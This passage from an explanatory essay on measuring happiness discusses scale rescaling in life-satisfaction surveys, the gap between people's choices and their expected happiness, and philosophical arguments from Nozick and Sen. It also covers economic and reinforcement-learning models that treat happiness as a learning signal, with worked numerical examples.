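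The average answer was 6.59 in 1959–63 and 6.81 in 1964–68. People surveyed in 1964–68 rated their lives five years earlier at 5.92 on average, which the memory correction of 0.12 raises to 6.04. They therefore reported an improvement of 6.81 − 6.04 = 0.77 points. For 1964–68, the shift version gives a corrected happiness of 6.59 + 0.77 = 7.36, and the stretch version gives 6.59 × 6.81 ÷ 6.04 = 7.43. The corrected figures in the table are in steps of the 1959 scale, so they can exceed 10.

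| Period | Average answer | Corrected, scale only shifts | Corrected, scale only stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–63 | 6.59 | 6.59 | 6.59 |
| 1969–73 | 6.52 | 8.13 | 8.43 |
| 1979–83 | 6.57 | 9.63 | 10.75 |
| 1989–93 | 6.49 | 10.45 | 12.23 |
| 1999–2003 | 6.87 | 12.27 | 16.20 |
| 2004–08 | 7.11 | 12.68 | 17.21 |

Happiness roughly doubles in the shift version and rises to 2.6 times its initial level in the stretch version, while income per head almost triples. The small rise in the uncorrected answers coincides with changes in the surveys, so it may not be real. If the scale both shifts and stretches, the true figure lies between the two corrected versions, provided people's idea of the best possible life rises at least as fast as their idea of the worst.

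Small errors add up because the calculation links nine changes. In the shift version, each extra 0.1 in m takes 0.9 points off the total rise. With the largest value that Prati and Senik tried, 0.6, the rise shrinks from 6.1 points to about 1.8. The rise would disappear if m were about 0.8, nearly seven times their estimate.

The largest change, in 1994–98, also depends on one survey for which only averages are available. The published table lists these averages as 7.10 for the present and 5.70 for five years earlier, but gives the difference as 0.40, not 1.40. If 0.40 is correct, the total rise in the shift version is one point smaller.

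### The pandemic and the war in Ukraine

The correction can also lower estimates of happiness. In 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, average reported life satisfaction rose slightly in Germany and France, although anxiety and depression became about 25% more common worldwide. Ukraine's average ladder score was the same in 2018 and in 2023, after the Russian invasion.

| | Average answers | Corrected, scale only shifts | Corrected, scale only stretches |
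|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2019 to 2020 | 7.61 to 7.69 | 7.30 to 6.71 | 7.30 to 6.71 |
| France, 2019 to 2020 | 6.60 to 6.72 | 6.72 to 6.61 | 6.72 to 6.61 |
| Ukraine, 2018 to 2023 | 4.66 to 4.67 | 4.66 to 2.66 | 4.66 to 3.26 |

Prati and Senik infer that people lowered their idea of the best possible life during these crises, and that this hid a fall in happiness. Ukraine's economy grew by 5.3% in 2023, so the corrected series does not simply follow national income.

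The French result is weaker than it looks because the whole fall comes from subtracting a memory error that the researchers had estimated among Americans. Before that correction, people in 2020 rated their current lives and their lives a year earlier the same, at 6.72. The German figures come from questions asked in 2022, when people may have remembered 2020 mainly as the year of lockdowns.

A memory error of 0.12 is much too small to explain the Ukrainian gap. In 2023, people rated their lives in 2018 at 6.56 on average, almost two points above the average rating given in 2018. They may have graded their lives more leniently during the war, or the war may have made them remember peacetime as happier than it was. Different people also answered in the two years, and the 2023 survey did not include those who had fled the country.

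### Life events and the effect of children

If the corrected figures are closer to people's true happiness, life events should explain more of the changes in them. In a West German panel from the 1980s, events such as marriage, job loss and disability, together with changes in income, explained 1.1% of the variation in yearly changes in reported life satisfaction. They explained 1.5% in the stretch version and 2.2% in the shift version. Among 990 people in a British online panel, the share rose from 2.8% to 11.2% in the stretch version and 10.0% in the shift version.

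This improvement could occur without rescaling. The corrected change is the difference between two answers from the same interview, given in the same mood and with the same habits of using numbers, so it should contain less noise than a comparison of interviews a year apart. A newly married man may also infer that he was less happy when single. Corrected changes predicted marriages and births in the following year better than uncorrected ones, but less noise could explain that too.

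Childbirth is the only event whose effect clearly changed direction. In the German data, having a child in the past year was associated with a fall of 0.15 points in the ordinary answers. After correction, it was associated with a rise of 0.20 points in the stretch version and a statistically insignificant rise of 0.05 in the shift version. Prati and Senik suggest that parents become happier but also raise their idea of the best possible life.

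That result depends on the size of the memory error, m. If m is 0.24 instead of 0.12, neither version shows a significant effect, and if it is 0.6, both show a clearly negative one. In the shift version, a constant error should not matter, because a regression's constant term would normally absorb it. The published equation has no constant term, so a general tendency to remember last year as worse can show up as an effect of childbirth. The British data add little because they include only 28 births and the ordinary answers there showed no fall.

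### Whether people remember how happy they were

The main objection to the method is that memory errors follow a pattern. An earlier paper, *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (Prati and Senik, 2020), analysed about 112,000 answers from a British panel in which people rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 7 every year. They also said whether they were more satisfied, less satisfied or about the same as a year before. The changes they reported matched the changes in their yearly ratings less than half the time.

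When people reported a change that their ratings didn't show, it was an improvement about twice as often as a decline. The direction of the error depended on how satisfied they were at the time. Among people who rated their lives 6 in two successive years but reported a change, 91% said they had become more satisfied. Dissatisfied people tended to exaggerate how much their lives had got worse.

In 2020 the two economists interpreted these gaps as errors of memory. In 2026 they interpreted similar gaps mostly as rescaling, after subtracting the same small memory error for everyone. But if happy people remember too much improvement and unhappy people too much decline, the average error should differ between populations. Americans, who averaged about 6.6 on the ladder, would seem to have become happier over time, and Ukrainians, who averaged 4.7 in 2023, would seem less happy. The corrected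 series changed in these directions, so memory errors could explain at least part of both results.

How much it accounts for depends on how the error grows over time. People asked how they felt two weeks ago may still remember their mood, or even their answer, but when asked how they felt five years ago, they may rely on a general belief that life gets better.

Prati and Senik don't claim to have separated adaptation from rescaling. The ordinary answers correctly measure happiness over time only if nobody rescales, and the corrected series does so only if nobody adapts. Prati and Senik consider both assumptions implausible and think the truth is probably in between. That seems right, but the American data are strong evidence of rising happiness only if people remember how they felt five years ago about as accurately as how they felt two weeks ago.

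Other evidence suggests that people both adapt and change how they use the scale. In the American online survey, 42% of people said their idea of the best possible life had risen over five years, and 20% said it had fallen. Reto Odermatt and Alois Stutzer used the German retrospective answers to study major life events and concluded that rescaling could not fully explain how satisfaction changed afterwards.

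Studies of illness and injury disagree about how common rescaling is. A Dutch team led by Christel van Leeuwen compared the current and recalled life satisfaction of people with spinal cord injuries and found substantial rescaling. Heather Lacey and colleagues found little in their study of patients. If Lacey's team is right, the surprisingly high ratings that many patients give their lives mostly reflect real adaptation. Rescaling could still be large in a national series, because fifty years of economic growth may change people's idea of the best possible life more than an illness does.

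### What this means for comparisons with other people

The same ambiguity affects the claim that happiness depends on relative income. People with richer neighbours may give lower ratings because they are less happy, or only because they grade their lives more strictly.

In the earlier invented example, doubling everyone's income raised reported happiness by 0.07 points instead of 0.35 because people compared themselves with others. If comparison changes only how people use the scale, growth is five times as valuable as it appears from their answers. Frank's case for taxing spending would also be much weaker, since a neighbour's new car would lower people's survey answers without making them less happy. His case would then rest only on the practical harms of competition.

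Randomised experiments don't resolve whether people's happiness changes or only their use of the scale. When the Finnish researchers told people that they ranked higher than they had thought, the news may have made them happier or lowered the standard by which they judged their incomes. Either would raise their answers. Luttmer's finding that people with richer neighbours worried more often about paying their bills is better evidence of real harm.

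Evidence from a migration lottery in New Zealand is similarly ambiguous. Steven Stillman and colleagues found that successful applicants had much higher real incomes and rated their current position above their position before the move, but did not report higher well-being than unsuccessful applicants. The researchers attributed this to rescaling, but the migrants may actually have been less happy because they now compared themselves with New Zealanders or missed home.

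People can't be fully adjusting the scale to local standards, because answers are much higher in rich countries than in poor ones. If people in rich countries do grade their lives more strictly, the real difference in happiness is larger than surveys show.

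## Whether people choose what makes them happiest

Even a perfect measure of happiness would not show whether people are trying to maximise it. Economists often assume they are when they use survey answers in place of utility. On that assumption, someone who chooses a job that makes her less happy must have made a mistake, perhaps because she expected to get used to the commute and didn't. We can't test this explanation with ordinary data, which record what people chose and how they felt afterwards but not how they expected to feel.

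Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, avoided the problem by asking the same people two questions about the same decision. In one example, a job pays $80,000 and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while another pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows only 6. Respondents said which job they thought would give them a happier life and which they thought they would choose. Someone who underestimates the harm of poor sleep will do so in both answers. If she says the first job would make her happier but she would take the second, mistaken beliefs about happiness can't explain the difference.

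The survey covered 13 such decisions and 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. On average, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. Disagreements were usually in the same direction.

| Decision between A and B | Both answers agree | A would make me happier, but I would choose B | B would make me happier, but I would choose A |
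|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep (A) or more income (B), national sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| More sleep (A) or more income (B), students | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Following a passion (A) or a practical career (B), students | 62% | 35% | 3% |
| A more social college (A) or a more selective one (B), students | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Higher relative income (A) or higher absolute income (B), students | 84% | 14% | 2% |
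| An apple (A) or an orange (B), students | 95% | 3% | 2% |

(The students' figures leave out those who expected to be equally happy either way.)

The researchers included the fruit as a check on their method because they expected people simply to choose what they would enjoy. The gaps were largest in decisions like those that students had named as important in their own lives. In all seven decisions involving money, people chose the money more often than they expected it to make them happier.

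Some students expected to be happier if they earned more than other people, but would still have chosen the higher absolute income. So even if comparisons affect happiness, people may not want to give up income for rank. But the Denver patients showed no clear difference between what they expected to make them happier and what they would choose on this question.

Students also predicted how each option would affect eleven other aspects of their lives. Their own expected happiness explained 38% of the variation in their choices, the other eleven aspects together explained 21%, and all twelve explained 41%. Expected happiness was therefore by far the best single predictor, but sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status still helped to predict choices when it was held constant.

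These choices were hypothetical, and people asked two similar questions may think they should give different answers. When the researchers asked each person only one of the two questions, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting it to make them happier fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points.

### Medical students and their residencies

The choice of a medical residency provides a stronger test because it is a real decision. After medical school, most American graduates spend three to seven years training in a hospital residency. They rank the programmes that interviewed them, and a central clearinghouse matches them to programmes using a method that gives almost everyone a reason to report their true preferences.

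For *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), Benjamin and the same three co-authors surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools soon after the students had submitted their rankings and before they knew the result. For each of their top four programmes, students predicted their happiness on a typical day, their life satisfaction and their position on the Cantril ladder, and rated nine features, such as the programme's prestige. The researchers then estimated how much weight each feature had in the students' actual rankings and in the rankings implied by their predictions. The table scales the weights so that the nine in each column have an average size of 1.

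| Feature of the programme | Actual ranking | Predicted happiness | Predicted life satisfaction | Predicted ladder position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Desirability for the student's partner | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Future career prospects | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Social life | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Life seeming worthwhile | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

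Suppose two programmes differ only in prestige, by 20 points on a 100-point scale. The estimates imply a 62% chance that a student ranked the more prestigious one higher, but only a 50% chance that she expected to be happier there.

Even so, predicted happiness was a fairly good guide to which of two programmes a student preferred. When students gave two programmes different scores, they had ranked the higher-scoring one higher in 71% of cases for happiness, 77% for life satisfaction and 80% for the ladder. This is possible because a programme that is better in every way comes first whatever weight each aspect gets. The weights matter when a student has to give up one thing for another, such as free evenings for prestige.

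The true gap may be larger than these figures, because students who had just submitted a ranking may have adjusted their predictions to justify it. But only about 18% of the students contacted completed the survey, and medical students may care more about prestige than most people do.

### Happiness now and happiness later

A student might choose a gruelling but prestigious programme to maximise happiness over her whole life, even if it makes her less happy during her residency. To test this, the researchers asked students how happy they expected to be not only during residency but also in the first ten years of their careers, in the rest of their careers and after retirement. They combined the four periods using the weights that best predicted the students' choices. The weight on prestige rose only from 0.0 to 0.2, and the weight on the partner's interests did not rise.

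Later happiness therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap, but students found it hard to predict. In more than half of the comparisons between two programmes, they gave both programmes the same score for each later period, so the test could have missed small differences that last for decades.

The period an answer about happiness covers also affects whether we should call a choice a mistake. Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton told some people to spend money on themselves and others to spend it on someone else. Those who spent it on someone else were happier later that day, although people generally expect the opposite. Armin Falk and Thomas Graeber found that people who gave money to charity were happier at the end of the experiment than people who received money, but less happy four weeks later. In their 2023 review, Benjamin and colleagues point out that keeping the money is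 clearly a mistake only if the answers reflect future happiness as well as present happiness.

The same problem affects the price of unemployment, which earlier came out as either a single payment or a yearly one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year out of work costs someone 10 units of well-being, all in that year, while an extra $1,000 a year adds 1 unit in each of the next twenty years. If future years count as much as the present one, the results are:

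| What the survey answers measure | Effect of unemployment | Effect of $1,000 more a year | Income that makes up for unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow utility | −10 | +1 | $10,000 for one year |
| Forward-looking utility | −10 | +20 | $500 a year for twenty years |

Both prices add up to $10,000. But a researcher sees only the ratio of the two coefficients and has to guess which row applies.

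The two prices are equal only if the effect of unemployment relative to that of income is the same in later years as in this one. That is unlikely in most surveys, because differences in income between people tend to last, while many spells of unemployment don't. An investment such as a hard degree may lower happiness now and raise it later, so even whether its effect is positive or negative could depend on the period measured.

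### Unhappy cities and imagined lives

People's choice of where to live also suggests that they want more than happiness. In *Unhappy Cities* (2016), the economists Edward Glaeser, Joshua Gottlieb and Oren Ziv found that people in declining American cities report being less happy than people elsewhere. Some people still move to these cities, and the newcomers seem to be as unhappy as long-term residents. The limited historical data suggest that residents were already unhappy when the cities were prosperous, so decline can't be the whole explanation. Glaeser and his colleagues conclude that people accept less happiness in exchange for other things, such as higher pay or cheaper housing.

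This evidence is weaker than the surveys of choices, because nobody asked the newcomers how happy they had expected to be. They may have misjudged the city or been unhappy before they came.

People's choices follow happiness more closely when they choose between descriptions of whole lives. Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, asked people in Britain and the United States to choose between lives high in happiness but low in something else and lives with the reverse. On average, the nearly 13,000 respondents preferred happiness to income, career success, education and family, but not to physical health. They also cared more about feeling good than about being satisfied with life, whereas in the residency study life satisfaction was closer to people's actual choices.

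The different methods may explain part of this. It is easier to prefer happiness to money when a survey names both than to turn down a particular job that pays $60,000 more. The results also depend on how much happiness and money each life contains. LSE's *Would you choose to be happy?*, a summary of the study, adds that richer people generally preferred money. It speculates that people who got rich without becoming as happy as they had hoped would rather dismiss happiness than question their goal. But people who care more about money may also be more likely to get rich.

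### What explains the gap

#### Happiness is one good among several

Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, and separately Miles Kimball and Robert Willis, treat happiness as one of the things that people want:

utility = U(happiness, family, purpose, status, …)

On this view, a well-informed person may give up some happiness for more of something else, just as she may give up some pay for more free time. If people wanted only their own happiness, other aspects of life would not help predict their choices once expected happiness was held constant. In the Cornell data, these aspects do help predict choices, and with few exceptions this also holds for individual decisions.

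The best evidence for this view would come from people who have experienced both options, still choose the one that makes them less happy, and do not regret it. The existing evidence is more indirect. When the researchers asked the Cornell students about any choices of the option they expected to make them less happy, only 7% called them a mistake, although 23% thought they would regret them.

In a pilot question, Benjamin and colleagues asked students whether they would rather be born in 1950 or 1990. Most chose 1990 and expected to be happier if born then. Among the students who chose the year in which they expected to be less happy, most also chose 1990. Economic growth could therefore give people something they want even if the Easterlin paradox is true and growth does not make them happier.

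#### People make mistakes

Daniel Kahneman argued that people often choose badly because they mispredict their feelings, and that their actual experience is a better guide to their welfare. But misprediction can't explain cases where people don't choose what they expect to make them happiest. People can also predict correctly and then ignore the prediction. Christopher Hsee and colleagues call one form of this "lay rationalism", which means giving too little weight to feelings and too much to things that seem more rational to care about, such as pay.

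If this is the explanation, people should regret such choices, or change them when someone points out the conflict. *Medical residency match applicants undervalue factors that predict stress and burnout* (Kaiser, Lench and Levine, 2022) provides some support. The researchers followed 182 students from shortly before they learned where they had matched until several months into their residencies, and concluded that applicants had given too little weight to things that later predicted stress. Still, this was a mistake only if avoiding the stress was worth more to the students than what they gained by accepting it.

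Kahneman later gave up on happiness, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*. Richard Layard's position is harder to test, because experiments on choice can show that people don't maximise happiness but can't show that they shouldn't. As a hedonist, he can accept that people knowingly choose other things and still hold that their lives go worse as a result.

#### The question is too narrow

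People may maximise something that deserves the name "happiness" but that survey questions only partly capture. For example, a question about a student's own happiness may miss how much she cares about her partner's. Answers to broader questions match people's choices somewhat better. Among the Denver patients, choices conflicted with expected life satisfaction in 11% of cases and with each of the two happiness measures in 17%.

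This explanation would gain support if researchers designed a new, broader question and it closed the gap for decisions they had not used in designing it. Combining existing questions has not closed the gap. In the residency study, indices of three and six questions reproduced the students' trade-offs no better than the ladder or life satisfaction alone. The question can also be broadened only so far. If it covered everything people care about, the answers would match their choices perfectly, but only because "happiness" would then mean "whatever people choose".

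The evidence fits the first explanation best, at least for important decisions. People give their own happiness more weight than anything else the researchers measured, but they also knowingly trade it for other things, and some of these trades are probably mistakes.

### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a more extreme choice. A machine could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Once inside, you would believe that everything was real. His argument can be set out in three steps:

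1. If only how our lives feel from the inside mattered to us, we would have no reason to refuse a machine that made them feel better.
2. We do have a reason to refuse, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.
3. So something matters to us besides how our lives feel.

Critics mostly attack the second step. People may refuse because they fear the machine will break down or because they dislike drastic change. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by telling students that they were already in such a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half wanted to stay. So people seem reluctant to plug in partly because they are attached to the life they know, though that is probably not the only reason.

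Hedonists can also accept that people want real achievements and real friends but deny that this shows what is good for them. Matthew Silverstein argues that we acquire such desires because pursuing real things usually makes us happy, and that the desires persist even in the imaginary case where they no longer help make us happy. He thus defends happiness as an account of what makes a life good, but concedes that people want other things.

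If Nozick is right, a broader survey question would not solve the problem. A woman in the machine would rate her life 10 out of 10 on any question, because she would believe she had the friends and achievements she wanted. Her answer would be sincere, but it would not reflect what Nozick thinks she has lost.

### Adapted deprivation

Amartya Sen's worry about people who have learned to expect little is also an argument about what makes a life good:

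1. People who live with lasting deprivation often lower their hopes to what seems possible and take pleasure in small things, because wanting more would only make them miserable.
2. They may therefore be fairly happy, and may have most of what they still want.
3. If a good life consisted of happiness or satisfied desires, their lives would be going fairly well.
4. But someone who is hungry, ill and unfree is badly off even if she has come to accept it.
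5. So a good life does not consist only of happiness or satisfied desires.

Sen cited a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. He thought the widows were more deprived but had learned not to complain. This is striking evidence that reports can be misleading, but it concerns health, which doctors can check, rather than happiness.

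One reply is that the first two steps describe few people, given the low ladder scores in the poorest countries and the evidence that people adapt only partly to unemployment and disability. But averages can't rule out complete adaptation in particular groups, such as women who have never been allowed to work.

A hedonist would reject the fourth step. He would say that if the widow really is happy, her life is going well in the way that matters most, and that we should feed her because hunger will eventually make her suffer or die. Many people find this hard to accept, but the fourth step assumes that happiness isn't everything, which is what the argument was meant to show.

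Adaptation can also be wise. Someone who loses the use of her legs and comes to care more about music than running may have adjusted well. Sen's argument therefore needs a way to tell wise adaptation from resignation. One test is whether a person would keep her present desires if she had real alternatives and knew what they were like. Another is Sen's own approach, which is to look at what people are able to do and be, whatever they want. Benjamin and colleagues note that on this approach neither happiness answers nor preferences reliably measure well-being, although both may be informative.

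Sen's objection therefore applies to choices as well as to happiness. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between being happy and being physically healthy. Happier people were more likely to choose the happy life, and healthier people the healthy one. People may come to value what they already have, so someone in poor health might undervalue a cure. But people who care more about their health may also look after it better, and surveying each person only once can't show whether the preference or the good health came first.

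## Happiness as an agent's own reward signal

Happiness may be a signal, like hunger or pain, that guides people towards other goals. This would help explain why people knowingly trade happiness for other things, which would be a mistake if happiness were the goal of everything they do. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of such signals. In most of them, happiness depends on how things go relative to a benchmark, which would explain why people get used to what they have and compare themselves with others.

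### Why the benchmark moves

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat natural selection as an employer designing a bonus scheme. The employee is a hunter-gatherer deciding where to look for fruit. Her genes can't determine the decision in advance, because only she can see where the fruit is today. But they can affect how happy a harvest of a given size makes her, and people whose feelings lead them to better choices leave more descendants.

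The model assumes that happiness has a floor and a ceiling, because the brain is finite, and that people can't tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is very small.

As a made-up example, suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 1 and she notices only differences of 0.05 or more. She must choose between a valley that yields 10 baskets of fruit and one that yields 11. If her happiness rises evenly from 0 at no baskets to 1 at 100, the valleys differ by 0.01, and she can't tell which is better. If it rises from 0 at 5 baskets to 1 at 15, they differ by 0.1, and she picks the right one. But in a good year the valleys might yield 60 and 61, and both would make her as happy as she can be. The range of yields over which her happiness rises therefore has to shift with conditions.

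In the simplest version of the model, the best design is a single step. The agent feels as good as possible if her harvest reaches a benchmark and as bad as possible if it doesn't. The benchmark is the harvest she could expect if she made the best choice. In a draft of the article, Rayo and Becker (2005) work out what this means in different environments.

| What affects her harvest, apart from her choices | Best benchmark |
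|---|---|
| Lasting conditions of her own, such as talent | Her own last harvest |
| Conditions she shares with her peers this year | Her peers' average harvest this year |
| Both | Her last harvest plus the change in her peers' average |

If both kinds of condition matter, people also get used to other people's success. Suppose everyone harvested 10 baskets last year, and this year one person still gets 10 while her peers average 14. Her benchmark is last year's 10 plus her peers' gain of 4, or 14, so she is unhappy. If nothing changes next year, her peers' gain is 0, her benchmark falls back to 10, and she is happy again. A neighbour who has always been richer should therefore bother her less than one who has just overtaken her. Most studies of neighbours' incomes don't separate these cases.

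In all these examples, average happiness is the same every year, however large the harvests become. Once people choose as well as they can, the harvest differs from the benchmark only because of luck.

The model shows that adaptation and comparison would be useful to a brain with these limits, but not that natural selection produced them for this reason. Rayo and Becker set out to explain patterns that were already known, so those patterns are only weak evidence for the model.

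### Reward, value and surprise

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error which actions have good results. The agent may be a program, or a simplified model of an animal or a person. At each step it acts, observes what happens and receives a number called the reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible, but each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, just as δ discounted future years in forward-looking utility. The expected total of these discounted rewards is the value of the agent's situation. The agent keeps an estimate of this value and corrects it when things go better or worse than expected. The difference between what happened and what was expected, which drives the correction, is called the temporal-difference error.

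Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose that this error is the agent's happiness:

happiness = reward + γ × new value estimate − old value estimate

They leave open whether such an agent feels anything.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the agent expects a reward of 10 at every step. The value is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or 20, and happiness is 10 + 0.5 × 20 − 20 = 0. Then the reward unexpectedly and permanently rises to 12, and the agent immediately realises that the change is permanent. The new value is 24, so happiness is 12 + 0.5 × 24 − 20 = 4. At the next step, happiness returns to 12 + 0.5 × 24 − 24 = 0, even though the agent still receives the higher reward.

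Half of the 4 comes from receiving 12 instead of 10, which Daswani and Leike call payout. The other half, 0.5 × (24 − 20), is good news about the future. Payout and news can have opposite signs, as in their example of an airline passenger who gets a free drink just as the intercom announces that the engines have failed.

They had a technical reason not to equate happiness with reward. If the two were the same, adding 100 to every reward would make an agent look much happier without changing any of its choices. Under their definition, the extra 100 makes no difference once the agent has learned to expect it. But multiplying every reward by ten still makes happiness ten times as large, also without changing any choices. The definition therefore can't be used to determine which of two agents is happier, and Robbins's objection to comparing people's satisfaction applies to machines too.

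Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. It can still be lucky or unlucky, but luck cancels out on average. An agent that knows how much reward it could get by acting optimally, but acts differently, has an expected happiness of zero or less.

Lasting happiness therefore requires an agent to keep underestimating its world. Suppose rewards are never negative and the agent's value estimate is fixed at −2. Its happiness is then at least 0 + 0.5 × (−2) + 2 = 1 at every step. But the agent chooses between actions by comparing its estimates, and if the estimates are all equally low, it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

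Low expectations can even make an agent less happy. In another of Daswani and Leike's examples, an agent can stay where it is and get a reward of 0 at every step, or take a reward of −1 to move somewhere it gets 2 at every step. With γ at 0.5, moving is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. A slightly pessimistic agent expects less from moving than from staying, so it never moves, and both its reward and its happiness stay at 0. A slightly optimistic agent moves, and its happiness is about −1 for one step and then about 2, which fades as it learns what to expect. Pleasant surprises are more likely when an agent expects little from what it already has, but it will miss them if it expects too little from other options to try them.

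### Evidence from gambling games

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) tested whether people's moods work in a similar way. In the laboratory, 26 people each made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, they rated their current happiness, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale. Their money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, but their happiness did not rise.

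Recent events explained the ratings much better than total earnings did. The model adds up the effects of earlier choices, with less weight on older ones. A reward from five rounds earlier had only about 8% of the effect of one just received. For a single gamble, using the laboratory weights that Daswani and Leike report, the effect is

change in happiness = 0.35 × expected outcome + 0.8 × (actual outcome − expected outcome)

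A good gamble raises happiness even before the result is known, as good news should. But higher expectations also make the result more disappointing, and on balance they lower happiness for any given result.

Rutledge and colleagues apply this to a delayed flight. Suppose an airline warns passengers of a 50% chance of a six-hour delay, and the delay then turns out to be one hour. If hours of delay work like money lost, the expected outcome is −3 and the actual outcome is −1. The total effect is 0.35 × (−3) + 0.8 × 2 = +0.55, so the average passenger ends up happier than if there had been no warning and no delay. (The researchers concede that such a warning might have other costs for the airline.)

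The researchers then put a shorter version of the game on smartphones, and 18,420 people played it. They split the players into 92 groups of about 200. In every group, happiness rose with guaranteed rewards, with the expected value of gambles and with better-than-expected results. Players' points increased over the game, but their happiness again did not.

Daswani and Leike tested their own definition on 17,658 of these players. They assumed that people estimate future rewards from the average of past ones.

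| Model | Average correlation with reported happiness |
|---|---|
| Daswani and Leike's definition | 0.56 |
| The same, with losses weighing more than gains | 0.60 |
| Rutledge and colleagues' model | 0.60 |
| Recent rewards only, without expectations | 0.59 |

The comparison is inconclusive, as Daswani and Leike say. The average expected reward in the game was close to zero, so a reward was usually almost equal to the amount by which it exceeded expectations.

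Other experiments better separate the effects of rewards and expectations. In one by Rutledge and colleagues, players saw the results of only half their gambles. When they saw a result, a larger reward raised happiness and a higher expectation lowered it. The model with expectations fitted slightly better than one with rewards alone. FORRT's replication database entry *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* lists a preregistered replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues that mostly confirmed the 2014 study's results. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (2026) also found, in laboratory, online and clinical data, that surprises affected mood more than expected values did.

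Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, varied the size of a reward independently of its probability. People's happiness followed surprises about how likely they were to win, the surprises that helped them learn the task, rather than the overall difference between the reward they got and the reward they expected. This supports the idea that happiness is a learning signal, but counts against a formula in which every unexpected pound adds to happiness.

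Some evidence suggests that social comparison also affects mood within minutes. In *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016) found that people's mood during a task with a partner depended on the partner's rewards as well as their own.

All these experiments measure mood during a game. Life evaluations don't reset as completely. Swedish lottery winners were still more satisfied many years after the draw, and people in rich countries, despite having had plenty of time to get used to their incomes, rate their lives far higher than people in poor ones. Daswani and Leike also acknowledge that their definition doesn't explain why some people are lastingly happier than others. Such a signal may therefore account for much of a person's mood over the next ten minutes but only part of their answer to a life satisfaction question.

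### Agents that are hard to satisfy

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether adaptation and comparison help an agent learn. They trained simple simulated agents to find food on a grid of squares, some of which held poison or traps. The food gave a reward of 1. But the agents learned from a different signal:

signal = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

Here r is the actual reward, Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took, and ρ is an aspiration level that the researchers set. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much the agent learns from reward, expectation and comparison. The researchers tried 1,330 combinations of weights, along with a range of aspiration levels, and judged each agent by the actual reward it collected. The table shows the average score of the best agent of each type.

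| Environment | Reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put and the agent can stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent lands on a random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped because it made the agents explore. With an aspiration of 0.95, an empty square gives a signal of −0.95, so the agent soon rates it below squares it hasn't tried, which start at 0. An agent that learns from reward alone rates every empty square at 0 until it first finds food, so it wanders at random.

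Comparison and expectation also help an agent stop returning to a place that no longer has food. In a simpler world of four squares, the reward-only agent's estimate for the food square rose towards 100, compared with 5 for the comparison agent and about 1 for the agent with both comparison and expectation. When the food moved, the reward-only agent kept returning to the empty square because its estimate fell so slowly.

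An aspiration can also be too high. On a larger grid, where food was harder to find, a version of the comparison agent learned to take a needlessly long route to it. Each meal sent the agent back to a starting square that it had come to rate very badly, so it began to avoid the meal. Adding expectation corrected this, because once the agent expected the starting square to be bad, an ordinary visit counted as better than expected. Lowering the aspiration by 10% halfway through the agent's life also corrected the problem.

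Dubey and colleagues treat the learning signal as the agent's happiness, and by that measure the most successful agents were usually somewhat unhappy. The happiest agents had very low aspirations and did badly. With an aspiration of −0.1, every empty square gives a signal of +0.1, so the agent has little reason to look for food.

Dissatisfaction did not always improve an agent's score. In a second set of experiments, agents chose repeatedly among ten options with random payoffs. When the options were almost equally good, comparison agents scored 4,786 and reward-only agents 4,792, but the comparison agents were constantly less happy. When the payoffs kept changing, an agent whose aspiration rose at every step scored 34,609, against 32,220 for the reward-only agent and 30,880 for one with a fixed aspiration. The agent with the rising aspiration grew less happy throughout its life, even as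 its rewards increased.

Whether these agents count as unhappy depends on the definition. Subtracting a fixed aspiration from every reward also lowers the agent's value estimates, so Daswani and Leike's measure would return to about zero once the agent had learned what to expect. The benefit of comparison also depends on how well the agent explores without it. When the payoffs were stable, a standard algorithm that deliberately tries uncertain options scored 4,876, more than any comparison agent. Since the agents compared their rewards with a number the researchers had chosen, the simulations provide little evidence about the effects of comparison with neighbours.

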